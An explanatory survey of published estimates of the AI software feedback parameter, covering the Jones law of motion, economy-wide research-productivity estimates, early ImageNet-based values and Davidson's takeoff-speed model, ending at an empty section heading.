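# Published estimates of the AI software feedback parameter, 2021 to 2026

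## What the parameter measures and how it is estimated

The software feedback parameter, r, measures how strongly progress in artificial intelligence (AI) software would drive further progress if AI systems did all the software research. AI systems improve when developers use more computing power (compute) or find better software, which here includes network architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a finished model. Software efficiency is the amount of AI performance that a fixed quantity of compute yields. If AI systems did all the software research, each gain in software efficiency would enlarge or improve the research workforce, which would then find the next gain sooner. But research fields commonly make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows down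 if r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, on a constant stock of hardware. The restriction to software matters because a feedback loop through software alone could run much faster than one that had to wait for factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that chips and data centres take years to build, whereas a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately.

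### The law of motion

The estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Economists have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods, apply it to software. It reads:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

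A is software efficiency, and its growth rate is the proportional gain per year. E is research input, measured in papers, authors, staff, tests, or a mix of staff and compute, depending on the estimate. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units and the overall pace.

The argument depends on the two exponents. λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research input at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that an unchanged team can sustain. If β is 0, improvements get no harder to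 find.

The software feedback parameter is the ratio of the two:

r = λ/β

Economists call this ratio the "returns to research effort". It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If λ = 1, solving the equation shows that A^β is proportional to the total research done so far, once that total is large enough for the starting point not to matter. Doubling the total then multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings, or r doublings. So if r is 2, a field that does as much research again as it has ever done will quadruple its efficiency. This also holds for other values of λ, as long as research input has been growing exponentially for some time.

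### Why 1 is the dividing line

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research and that the compute they run on stays fixed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by the research organisation where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho worked, makes the usual simplification. Research input is the stock of compute multiplied by the efficiency with which AI systems turn compute into research, so E = c·A, where c is constant. Putting this into Jones's law gives:

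growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (c·A)^λ = constant · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as A rises if λ − β is positive, which is equivalent to r > 1, and falls if λ − β is negative. At r = 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

If λ = 1 and r = 2, then β is 0.5 and the growth rate is proportional to the square root of A, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 and the one after that 6. The intervals keep shrinking by the same factor, so an infinite number of doublings would take only about 41 months. If λ = 1 and r = 0.5, then β is 2 and each doubling halves the growth rate. The doublings then take 12 months, 24 months and 48 months. Efficiency still grows without limit, but only linearly.

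The infinity in the first case is an artefact of the equation. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 because AI progress will reach computational and physical limits. They also note that some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are, and that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below what an intelligence explosion would involve. A value above 1 is therefore best read as a claim about the direction of change while that value lasts.

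Two fields with the same r can also accelerate at quite different rates, because the exponent λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r) and so depends on λ as well. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 2, but the growth rate rises by a factor of only 1.19 per doubling, compared with 1.41 in the example above. Chan and colleagues give an illustration in which λ − β is 0.39, so the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.31 per doubling and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

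The threshold of 1 also applies only to this set-up. Erdil and colleagues show that in a model of a whole economy that reinvests part of its output in more capital, growth becomes explosive once r plus capital's exponent in production exceeds 1, which is an easier condition to meet. If the model is right, an r below 1 therefore rules out runaway growth from software alone, but not from software and hardware together.

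### The growth-ratio shortcut

Estimators rarely have enough data to measure λ and β. What they usually have is two average growth rates, one for efficiency and one for research input, and under steady growth these are enough for r. If A grows at a constant rate, the left side of Jones's law does not change, so the right side cannot change either. On the right, A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A while E^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of E. The two have to cancel:

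β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of E

and therefore

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

The growth rates here are in natural log units (log points) per year, so doubling every year is a rate of 0.69. Suppose efficiency quadruples each year and research input doubles. The rates are 1.39 and 0.69, and their ratio, r, is 2. If efficiency doubles each year and input triples, the rates are 0.69 and 1.10, and r is about 0.63. Ordinary percentages would give the wrong answer. In the first example, r would be 300% divided by 100%, or 3.

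Erdil and colleagues call this division the naive method and consider it suitable for back-of-the-envelope work. Its weakness is that it assumes steady growth. A team whose size has not changed for five years will still have made some progress, so the method divides a positive number by zero and returns an infinite r, whatever the true value. It underestimates r just after a hiring spree, when the input has jumped but the results have yet to arrive. For the chess engine Stockfish, whose records are detailed enough for a proper statistical fit, the naive method gives 2.4 and the fit gives 0.83, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

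Most fields have too little data to fit the law properly. It has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), and each pair of successive efficiency measurements gives one equation, so even noiseless data would need to cover four dates. Real data are noisy, so a fit requires more.

The steady growth that the shortcut relies on also makes it harder to fit λ and β separately. When efficiency and input both grow exponentially, their logarithms rise together at constant rates, and λ = 2 with β = 1 explains the record exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.25. The data then determine the ratio but not the two exponents. Erdil and colleagues find that American productivity and the number of American researchers correlate so closely (0.974) that 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three for distinguishing λ from β. A published r can therefore be reasonably firm while the λ and β printed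 beside it, and any forecast of how fast an explosion would go, are close to guesswork.

### Three kinds of efficiency

A in the equation stands for software efficiency, but researchers measure at least three different things under that name.

Training efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Inference efficiency, sometimes called runtime efficiency, is the inverse of the compute needed to run a model at that level. Sample efficiency is the inverse of the amount of data or experience a system needs to reach that level.

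Eth and Davidson collect measurements of training, inference and sample efficiency. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute needed to train a system to a set standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so training efficiency doubled about every 16 months. The compute needed to run such systems fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so inference efficiency doubled about every 15 months. For systems that learn to play Atari games, a separate analysis found that sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score used as the standard. These rates are similar, but the definitions don't require this, and similar growth rates would not by themselves imply similar values of r.

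Only inference efficiency fits the step E = c·A without further assumptions. If running a model of given ability takes half as much compute, the same data centre can run twice as many copies, which doubles the automated workforce. Training efficiency instead lets a developer train a more capable model on the same budget, which need not increase the number of copies. To keep the equation, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to these capability gains, an assumption they describe as potentially questionable. It could easily be too cautious, since a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one outstanding one, but there is little evidence either way.

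Sample efficiency is even less closely related to the size of the workforce. A system that learns from less experience is useful, especially where experience is slow or expensive to gather, but this does not necessarily allow more copies to run. Epoch AI therefore warns that the line at r = 1 "doesn't always have a big qualitative significance" for its own estimates, because its computer vision estimate concerns training efficiency and its estimate for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) concerns sample efficiency.

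Estimates of r for AI research have relied largely on training efficiency. Chan and colleagues say that it is unknown how similar r would be for inference efficiency, and that a good measure would combine the two.

Some progress falls outside all three measures. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to conversation and giving it a simple interface. Users clearly got a better product, but the improvement is hard to express as a saving in compute. The line between efficiency gains and capability gains is also blurred, because a developer can use a gain in training efficiency to train a larger and more capable model.

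### Researchers and experimental compute

AI research uses computing power as well as labour, because researchers have to test each idea, usually by training models with and without it. This experimental compute is separate from the compute that runs the automated researchers. In a software intelligence explosion, labour grows but experimental compute does not, so the relevant value of r may be much lower than for a research effort in which both grow.

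The parameter r has two versions. All-input r is its value when labour and experimental compute both grow, and labour-only r is its value when labour grows but experimental compute stays fixed.

To get from one to the other, an estimator needs a view on how far labour can stand in for experiments. A common choice is the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

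E = L^(1−s) · K^s

Here L is labour, K is experimental compute, and s is compute's share, which in a competitive market equals the fraction of research spending that goes to compute. If K stays fixed, doubling L multiplies E by only 2^(1−s). In Jones's law this shrinks the exponent on labour from λ to (1 − s)·λ and leaves β alone, so:

labour-only r = (1 − s) × all-input r

An all-input r of 2 corresponds to a labour-only r of 1 if compute is half of research spending, and to 0.67 if compute is two thirds. Software alone can accelerate only if all-input r exceeds 1/(1 − s), where s is compute's share of research spending. That threshold is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second.

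An estimate that counts only people as input does not, in general, give labour-only r. Suppose efficiency quadruples each year while staff and experimental compute both double. Efficiency then doubles twice for each doubling of staff, which gives an estimate of 2. Counting both inputs together also gives 2, because they grow at the same rate. The headcount estimate therefore equals all-input r, whereas labour-only r is 1 if compute's share is one half. If compute had grown faster than staff, the headcount estimate would exceed even all-input r, because gains from the extra compute would be attributed to the researchers. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that, because AI software improved during years of rapid growth in compute, estimates from those years probably overstate the r that would hold if compute stayed constant.

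The conversion is accurate only if the Cobb-Douglas form is, and that form allows labour to make up for missing experiments at a steadily worsening rate. If researchers could extrapolate well from small tests, the loss would be smaller than the formula implies. If each advance needed its own large experiment, extra labour would soon add almost nothing, and no value of r would produce acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available support the pessimistic case if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

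### What an interval around r expresses

When the only evidence on efficiency is one average growth rate, the data cannot determine all of the law's unknowns. Erdil and colleagues handle this with Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values before any data are considered, and then shift probability towards the values that make the observed growth likely. This gives a credible interval, the range that holds a stated share of the probability, often 90%.

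Their prior is deliberately vague. It gives λ and β, independently of one another, a median of 1 and a 90% range from about 0.08 to 12.7. This implies a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5 for the ratio r, so before any data are used, r is equally likely to be above or below 1. The top of this range for r is about 1,400 times the bottom. After updating on a single growth rate, the top is only about 3 to 13 times the bottom in the four software fields that they treat this way.

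Some of that narrowing comes from the set-up. To choose a typical pace of progress for the prior, the survey assumes that efficiency and research input tend to grow exponentially together, a pattern it reports across many fields. The shortcut is correct under this same condition, so most of the Bayesian medians are unsurprisingly close to the shortcut's estimates. The survey acknowledges that the choice is "quite significant". When observed progress is much slower than the assumed pace, the calculation tends to attribute part of the difference to diminishing returns, and so gives a low r.

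Within those assumptions, the interval shows which combinations of λ, β and random variation could have produced the observed gain, and it is wider when the observation does little to distinguish among them. But it depends on Jones's law being correct, which one data point cannot test. It also treats the measured efficiency gain as exact, although that gain is an estimate and often a rough one. Erdil and colleagues say that such intervals "do not fully capture the uncertainty".

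The interval also leaves out uncertainty about which research input to count, which can matter more than the uncertainty it includes. In a young field, the number of specialists grows quickly from a small base, while the wider discipline that supplies many of their ideas grows more slowly. If efficiency and the number of specialists both double each year while the wider discipline grows by 40%, counting the specialists gives an r of 1 and counting the discipline gives about 2. A 90% interval around either figure would not account for the possibility that the other count is the right one.

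## Economy-wide estimates used as a starting point (to 2021)

Much of the early evidence on r came from economists studying why growth in rich countries had not sped up even though research had expanded enormously. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in industries, products and individual firms. Its leading example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

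### From research spending to r

Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure progress in the whole economy by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In the 2017 working-paper version of the study, they measure research input by dividing American investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of skilled workers the money could have hired, so higher salaries do not count as more research. Most of the investment is research and development, but it also includes spending on software, music, books and films.

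This input grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth slowed somewhat. TFP growth per researcher, which the economists call research productivity, therefore fell 41-fold. The larger workforce accounts for a factor of 23, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of just under 2.

To get from here to β, the economists set λ to 1. Research productivity in Jones's law is then θ · A^(−β), which shrinks at β times the growth rate of A, so:

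β = rate of decline in research productivity / growth rate of A

American research productivity fell by 5.3% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%. β is 3.4 in the working paper and, according to Erdil and colleagues, 3.1 in the published article. If λ is 1, r equals 1/β, which is about 0.32 using the published value.

An r of 0.32 means that doubling the country's cumulative research would raise productivity by about 25%. AI software with the same λ and β would be far from an explosion. If the first doubling of efficiency took 12 months, the next would take more than four years.

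### How far the fields differ

Bloom and colleagues calculate β the same way for several narrower fields. The table converts their working-paper values into r, again with λ set to 1.

| Field and measure of progress | Period | β | r = 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Semiconductors, transistor density | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, yield | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
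| Soybeans, yield | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat, yield | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Cotton, yield | 1969–2009 | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.40, or undefined |
| Firms, sales | three decades | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Firms, market value | three decades | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, employment | three decades | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Firms, sales per employee | three decades | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Medicine | 1968–2015 | none given | none |

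Each crop has two values because the economists ran two versions of the calculation. In one version for cotton, research productivity rose by 1.3% a year. This makes β negative, meaning that improvements were getting easier to find, and λ/β has no useful meaning in that case.

Semiconductors have by far the highest r, even though research productivity fell faster there (6.8% a year) than in the economy as a whole. This is because β measures that decline relative to the rate of progress, and transistor density grew by about 35% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew so quickly that it was worth greatly expanding research in the field, which pushed research productivity down.

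The firm-level values are close to the threshold of 1, but they are less reliable. They come from American listed companies that report research spending, and the economists exclude decades in which a firm's sales, or whichever measure they are using, shrank. Sales and employment can also grow for reasons unrelated to new ideas, as the economists acknowledge, so opening more shops will make a company's research look more productive than it is.

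Medicine has no β to convert. Bloom and colleagues count new drugs, or gains in survival from cancer and heart disease, and these are not exponential growth rates, so the value of β would depend on the units. Research productivity still fell by 3.5% a year for new drugs and by 0.6% to 10.1% a year for the diseases, depending on the disease and on whether they counted publications or clinical trials. In two of the cancer series, it rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Bloom and colleagues take this as a hint that ideas in some fields get easier to find at first and harder later.

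The comparisons that the table does allow also depend on the choice of units. Measuring chip progress by the square of transistor density instead of density itself would double the growth rate from 35% to 70% a year and r from 5 to 10, with the same researchers and the same chips. Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that grows exponentially when research input does, but density and its square both meet that condition. The gap between 0.3 for the economy and 5 for chips is therefore partly due to the choice of measure and not only to differences between the fields.

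### The replication for US productivity

Erdil and colleagues again used the American series, with yearly figures from 1948 to 2014. TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the growth-ratio shortcut gives an r of 0.27. They then fitted a version of Jones's law that allows for random fluctuations, choosing the λ and β that make the observed path of TFP most likely. This gave a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, for an r of 0.245.

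To check how much chance could have affected the estimate, Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data. In the runs where λ was positive, the median r was 0.251, close to 0.32, with a standard error of 0.056. But in 6 of the 100 runs λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. With those runs included, the standard error of r rises to 17.4, and they say it should really be infinite.

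The tidy result therefore depends on assuming that research input has a positive effect. Erdil and colleagues tested the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that research input has no effect on productivity, and got a p-value of 0.13. If there were no effect, evidence at least this strong for one would still turn up about 13% of the time. They conclude that the data set "only provides weak evidence" that this input influences this output.

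Because the two series are so closely correlated, many other quantities that rose steadily after the war would probably fit about as well. The belief that research drives productivity therefore has to rest on evidence other than these 66 yearly changes, though this is not evidence that research is useless.

Readers who are confident that this spending series captures the relevant research can keep a value of roughly 0.25 to 0.32 for r. They can also be fairly confident that r is below 1, because the shortcut would reach 1 only if research input had grown by 1.41% a year instead of 5.15%. Readers who doubt the series have little reason to trust either the 0.32 estimate or its small standard error.

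There are decent reasons to doubt these estimates. Erdil and colleagues point out that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, and that the extra researchers attracted by more money may be less productive than average. TFP is also inferred from a model rather than observed. If some of its growth came from moving workers and capital to better uses, new ideas explain less of it, and r is even lower.

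The broader finding of Bloom and colleagues is better supported than the numerical estimate of β. Clancy's short review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable consensus about what the data show, despite intense debate. By the usual measures, constant research effort does not produce a constant rate of progress. This supports a β above zero but provides little evidence about its size.

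### Davidson's report on explosive growth

The economy-wide figure was first used in discussions of AI mainly to argue against runaway growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) asked whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. A sceptic could say that automating research would not lead to runaway growth if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate.

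Davidson writes the law of motion with a different exponent, φ (phi), where φ = 1 − β, so the β of 3.1 becomes a φ of −2.1. When λ is 1, a φ above zero corresponds to an r above 1. The report accepts −2.1 as the estimate for the American economy but gives several reasons why it is not conclusive.

The reason that Davidson finds most convincing concerns the production of goods, not research. Suppose AI systems and robots could do all the work in the economy. Output would then be proportional to technology multiplied by capital, and reinvesting part of it would make capital grow at this rate:

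growth rate of capital = investment share × A − depreciation rate

Any improvement in A raises that rate. Capital now includes the AI researchers, so research input grows ever faster, which eventually outweighs any fixed β. The whole-economy condition for explosive growth is that r plus capital's exponent exceeds 1. Full automation is the extreme case, where capital's exponent is 1 and any positive r is enough. An r of 0.32 is then compatible with explosive growth, but only if that growth comes through factories and robots as well as software.

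Davidson also argues that the average may be wrong for the fields that matter most, computer hardware and AI software, which largely determine how fast an AI workforce grows. The report takes a φ of 0.8 for hardware from Bloom and colleagues, equivalent to an r of 5. It takes a φ of 0.85 for machine-learning software, equivalent to an r of about 6.7, from data by Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the replication. If φ is above zero in those fields, the number of AI systems could grow faster and faster and speed up research everywhere else, even if φ is below zero on average.

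The 2021 report used 0.32 for the economy and a value about 20 times as high for machine learning. Neither figure is a reliable measurement of software. Because r = 1/(1 − φ), small errors in φ become very large errors in r when φ is close to 1. For example, a φ of 0.75 would give an r of 4, and a φ of 0.95 would give 20. The software figure also describes a measure of performance, which has the same problem of units as transistor density. Davidson concludes from it only that a negative φ for the economy does not show that automated AI research would fail to accelerate growth.

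Davidson's report puts the probability of explosive growth at more than one in three if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, and at more than 10% this century overall. An appendix gives his own estimate for this century as about 30%. These probabilities are judgements about the whole argument, including possible bottlenecks in regulation, materials and physical experiments, rather than calculations from r.

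### Should economy-wide values serve as a prior for AI software?

A forecaster who knows little about AI software could start from the record of other fields and then adjust. That record covers decades in which the easy discoveries ran out, whereas a new field may have data only from its best years. Using many fields also guards against looking only at those famous for rapid progress. Davidson concedes that forecasting explosive growth involves claiming that the returns to AI research will ultimately be much greater than average returns over the past century, and such a claim should require evidence.

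Excluding the negative value for cotton, r in the table ranges from 0.14 to 5, a factor of about 36. This range is much narrower than the deliberately vague prior of Erdil and colleagues, but it still includes values above and below 1. The fields are also not a random sample, because Bloom and colleagues kept the cases in which they could match research to results. They dropped others, such as the falling price of light, because too many kinds of research had contributed.

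Using 0.32 alone would be harder to defend. It is an estimate for the whole economy, including farming and retail as well as software, and its unit is national productivity. Semiconductors, the field in the table closest to AI software, have the highest value. However, the input in the economy-wide estimate is all research spending, including equipment, so 0.32 is closer to an all-input r than to a labour-only r. A sceptic who uses it as a guide to a software intelligence explosion should therefore reduce it further. If compute's share of research spending were one half, the Cobb-Douglas conversion would give 0.16.

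Economy-wide parameters make more sense for economy-wide questions. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse used them in 2025 to consider how far AI could speed up technological progress in general. That question spans many fields, so an average over many fields is at least relevant to it.

By early 2025 Davidson was starting from measurements of software itself, but he still used evidence from other fields for one of his several adjustments, which assumed that r would fall over time. He reasoned that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software, so software may come to resemble the average field as it matures. He guessed that software was about ten tenfold improvements away from its physical limits, and that r would fall by an equal amount with each one until it reached zero. An r of 1.7 would then lose 0.17 each time and drop below 1 after a little over four tenfold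 improvements.

Physical limits mean that r must eventually fall, but a steady decline is much more speculative. Transistor density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a roughly three-million-fold gain, and r still averaged about 5 over that period. It may have declined within those years, but it clearly did not drop to the level of an ordinary field after the first few tenfold gains. For software, r could stay high for a long time and then drop abruptly, or it could already be falling. The economy-wide data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

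## The first values for AI software in a takeoff model (2022 to 2023)

The first efficiency figures that forecasters could use to estimate r for AI software came from image recognition, where researchers had tested many systems on the same photographs. Forecasters have since turned to longer records and to language models, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) examines. The values of r based on the early image recognition figures are therefore now mainly of historical interest.

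### Two measurements from ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test for image classifiers. In the OpenAI study *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute later designs needed to match the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models with few adjustments and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) used in training. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, which means that training efficiency grew by 0.52 log points per year. Moore's law in its original form would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

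Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published results instead of retraining anything. Their data cover more than 100 classifiers and include each one's accuracy, year, training compute and number of training images. In the model, accuracy depends on "effective" compute and "effective" data, which grow both with the physical quantities and with the passing years. The compute part is:

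log of effective compute = constant + a · (year − 2012) + b · log(compute)

Here a measures how much a later date helps when compute is the same, and b measures how much extra compute helps in the same year. Doubling compute adds b · log 2, and better software takes (b/a) · log 2 years to add the same amount. With the central estimates of 0.159 for a and 0.154 for b, that is about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on resampled data and report a mean of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. In log points, training efficiency grew by 0.93 per year, with a range from 0.33 to 2.34.

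The same fit provides little evidence that sample efficiency improved. Effective data grew by 0.38 log points per year relative to the number of images, but the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 1.34.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies are statistically compatible, since 16 months is well inside the interval around 9 months. Erdil and Besiroglu still offer two reasons for the difference, neither very convincing.

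They argue that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target because early designs could reach it with moderately more compute, which makes later designs appear to save little. But their own model gives a halving time of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's 63%, and 6.7 months for 80%. The halving time changes greatly only near the top of the range, falling to 0.67 months at 88%, because early designs might need almost unlimited compute to score that well. The choice of AlexNet therefore explains little of the gap between 16 months and 9.

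They also suggest that the measured improvement is too small because re-implementing an old design with modern software libraries gives it the benefit of later progress. But the studies count operations, and a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time. The effect could matter if the studies had measured training time instead.

A more likely cause is that the studies measured different things. Hernandez and Brown retrained models to a single, modest level of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations and used results at the scale each model's developers chose. They point out that some designs help only at large scale, and a test at AlexNet's level could miss much of that advantage. Their estimate is also imprecise. They assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year.

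### Counting the researchers

The input figures came from Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation on whether machine-learning models are getting harder to find. According to Clancy's newsletter, *What's New Under the Sun*, Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the unique authors who published on each topic, using the Web of Science and arXiv databases. He compared this with progress on standard benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision, and used a statistical model to estimate research productivity. Effort rose considerably, but the pace of progress did not visibly increase. In Jones's law, this implies that β is above zero.

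Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) converts these counts into growth rates for 2012 to 2020. Besiroglu had weighted the authors in each country by the average salary of scientists there, and Davidson subtracted inflation. The resulting input grew 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in natural language processing and 42% in machine learning on graphs (data about connected items).

Davidson suspects that these input growth rates are too high, and lower rates would mean a higher r. The number of distinct authors may not track the number of full-time researchers, and weighting by national salaries doesn't account for the fact that many newcomers within a country are young. The growth-ratio shortcut also works best with cumulative input, which grows more slowly than annual input when a field has recently sped up its hiring.

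### The value Davidson chose

Davidson divided the 52% growth in efficiency from the AlexNet study by the 20% growth in vision research and rounded the result to 2.5. He halved this to 1.25 and used that as the model's central value. For his Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs, he set bounds of 0.8 and 5.

The halving follows Ajeya Cotra's earlier biological anchors report, which forecasts when developers will have enough compute to train transformative AI. Cotra assumed that software for such a system would improve about half as fast as software for ImageNet. Researchers working on ImageNet can quickly see whether an idea has helped, which is harder for a system that nobody has built. Davidson adds that the areas people choose to measure may be the ones that progress fastest. But he also notes, as an argument against the halving, that some algorithmic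 improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so efficiency could be rising faster for advanced systems than for ImageNet.

How far r is above 1 depends heavily on the choices of input and output. The table applies the shortcut to each combination.

| Research input | 16-month doubling | 16-month doubling, halved progress | 9-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 20% a year | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
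| Language processing, 36% a year | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Graphs, 42% a year | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Only the first row matches vision results with vision researchers. The other rows are still relevant because one reason for the halving is that advanced AI may depend on average progress across the whole field. If so, the input should also be an average. The three growth rates average 33%, which with halved progress gives an r of about 0.8, the same as Davidson's low bound. The central value of 1.25 is therefore weak evidence that r exceeds 1.

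Davidson also mistakenly calls the 16-month figure a fall in runtime compute, when Hernandez and Brown measured training compute. Only a fall in runtime compute directly lets the same chips run more AI researchers. He acknowledges elsewhere that training and runtime efficiency could grow at different rates, but mostly treats them as the same.

His notation also differs slightly. He defines r as 1/β, which equals λ/β in the main calculation because he sets λ to 1 there.

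### How r enters the simulation

Open Philanthropy published the research, which estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to 100%. Davidson calls AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks artificial general intelligence (AGI). Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a website where users can enter their own values.

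The model tracks effective compute, which is spending on compute multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys and by software efficiency relative to 2020. Training runs that use more effective compute produce AI that can do more tasks. In the central case, AGI requires a training run equivalent to 10^36 FLOP with 2020 software. Davidson expects AI that can do 20% of tasks to require about 10,000 times less, though he would not be surprised by a factor as small as 10 or as large as 100 million.

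In the simplest version of the model, research input to software in a given year is:

research input = L^(1−f) · C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute running AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI performs. The model adds each year's input to a running total, and every 1% increase in that total raises software efficiency by r%. Higher efficiency increases C, because the same chips can do more research, and f, because the same training budget produces a more capable system.

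Most software growth initially comes from people. Davidson assumes that human research input will grow by 25% a year once governments and companies recognise what AI could be worth. With r = 1.25, this gives software growth of 31% a year. AI's contribution to input growth is f, the share of tasks it performs, multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows by 100% a year, AI contributes more than people do once it performs about a quarter of the tasks. This happens somewhat later in the full model, because tasks that AI cannot yet do become more important as the others get cheaper.

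The value of 1.25 applies only at the start, because r falls steadily in the model as software approaches physical limits, an assumption Davidson still made in 2025. If r starts at 1.25, it drops below 1 after a fifth of the remaining tenfold gains in software, compared with three fifths if it starts at 2.5. Software would keep improving in the years before AGI, so in a simulation that starts at 1.25, r could easily be below 1 by the time AI does all the research.

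### What happens when r crosses 1

Davidson calls the case above the threshold a "software singularity" and the case below it a "software fizzle". A singularity would shorten the takeoff and allow software to improve by many orders of magnitude within months of AGI, without new chips. But he does not think it guarantees a fast takeoff, since each doubling may take only slightly less time than the one before. A fizzle does not guarantee a slow takeoff either, because in his simulations software is almost always doubling in less than six months by the time AGI arrives, even without a singularity.

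The reason is the size of the AI workforce. Davidson estimates that doubling software efficiency took about 40,000 researcher-years when he wrote (20,000 people for two years) and might take 100 times as much, or 4 million, by the time of AGI. If developers could then run 100 million AI researchers, each as productive as a person, these figures imply a doubling in about two weeks, although Davidson writes "~1 months". He also warns that the simulation does not model bottlenecks caused by computational experiments.

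The next table assumes the first doubling takes two weeks and applies Jones's law with λ = 1, fixed compute and a constant r. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 49 weeks |
| 1 | 1 | 20 weeks |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 12 weeks |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 0.57 | 5 weeks |

Software would improve a thousandfold within a year even at Davidson's low bound of r = 0.8, and the result does not change abruptly at r = 1. The threshold matters more for later gains. The next ten doublings would take more than five years at r = 0.8 but about three weeks at r = 1.25, though physical limits could intervene first. These estimates all assume that the first doubling takes weeks. If a shortage of experimental compute stretched it to a year, the first thousandfold gain would take about 25 years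 at r = 0.8.

The simulated takeoff also depends on much more than r. Davidson reports that raising r from 1.25 to 2.5 brings AGI forward by about three years and makes takeoff faster, but both values are above the threshold. He regards the compute needed to train AGI as the most important uncertain input to takeoff speed, followed by the gap between that requirement and the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of tasks.

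In the central scenario in an appendix to the report, AI takes 5.0 years to go from 20% to 100% of economic tasks, compared with 14.0 years if it does nothing to speed up its own development. The 5.0-year figure falls to 0.4 years under more aggressive assumptions and rises to 27 years under more conservative ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the published work, gives the headline prediction as about three years.

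### From the 2021 report to the 2023 model

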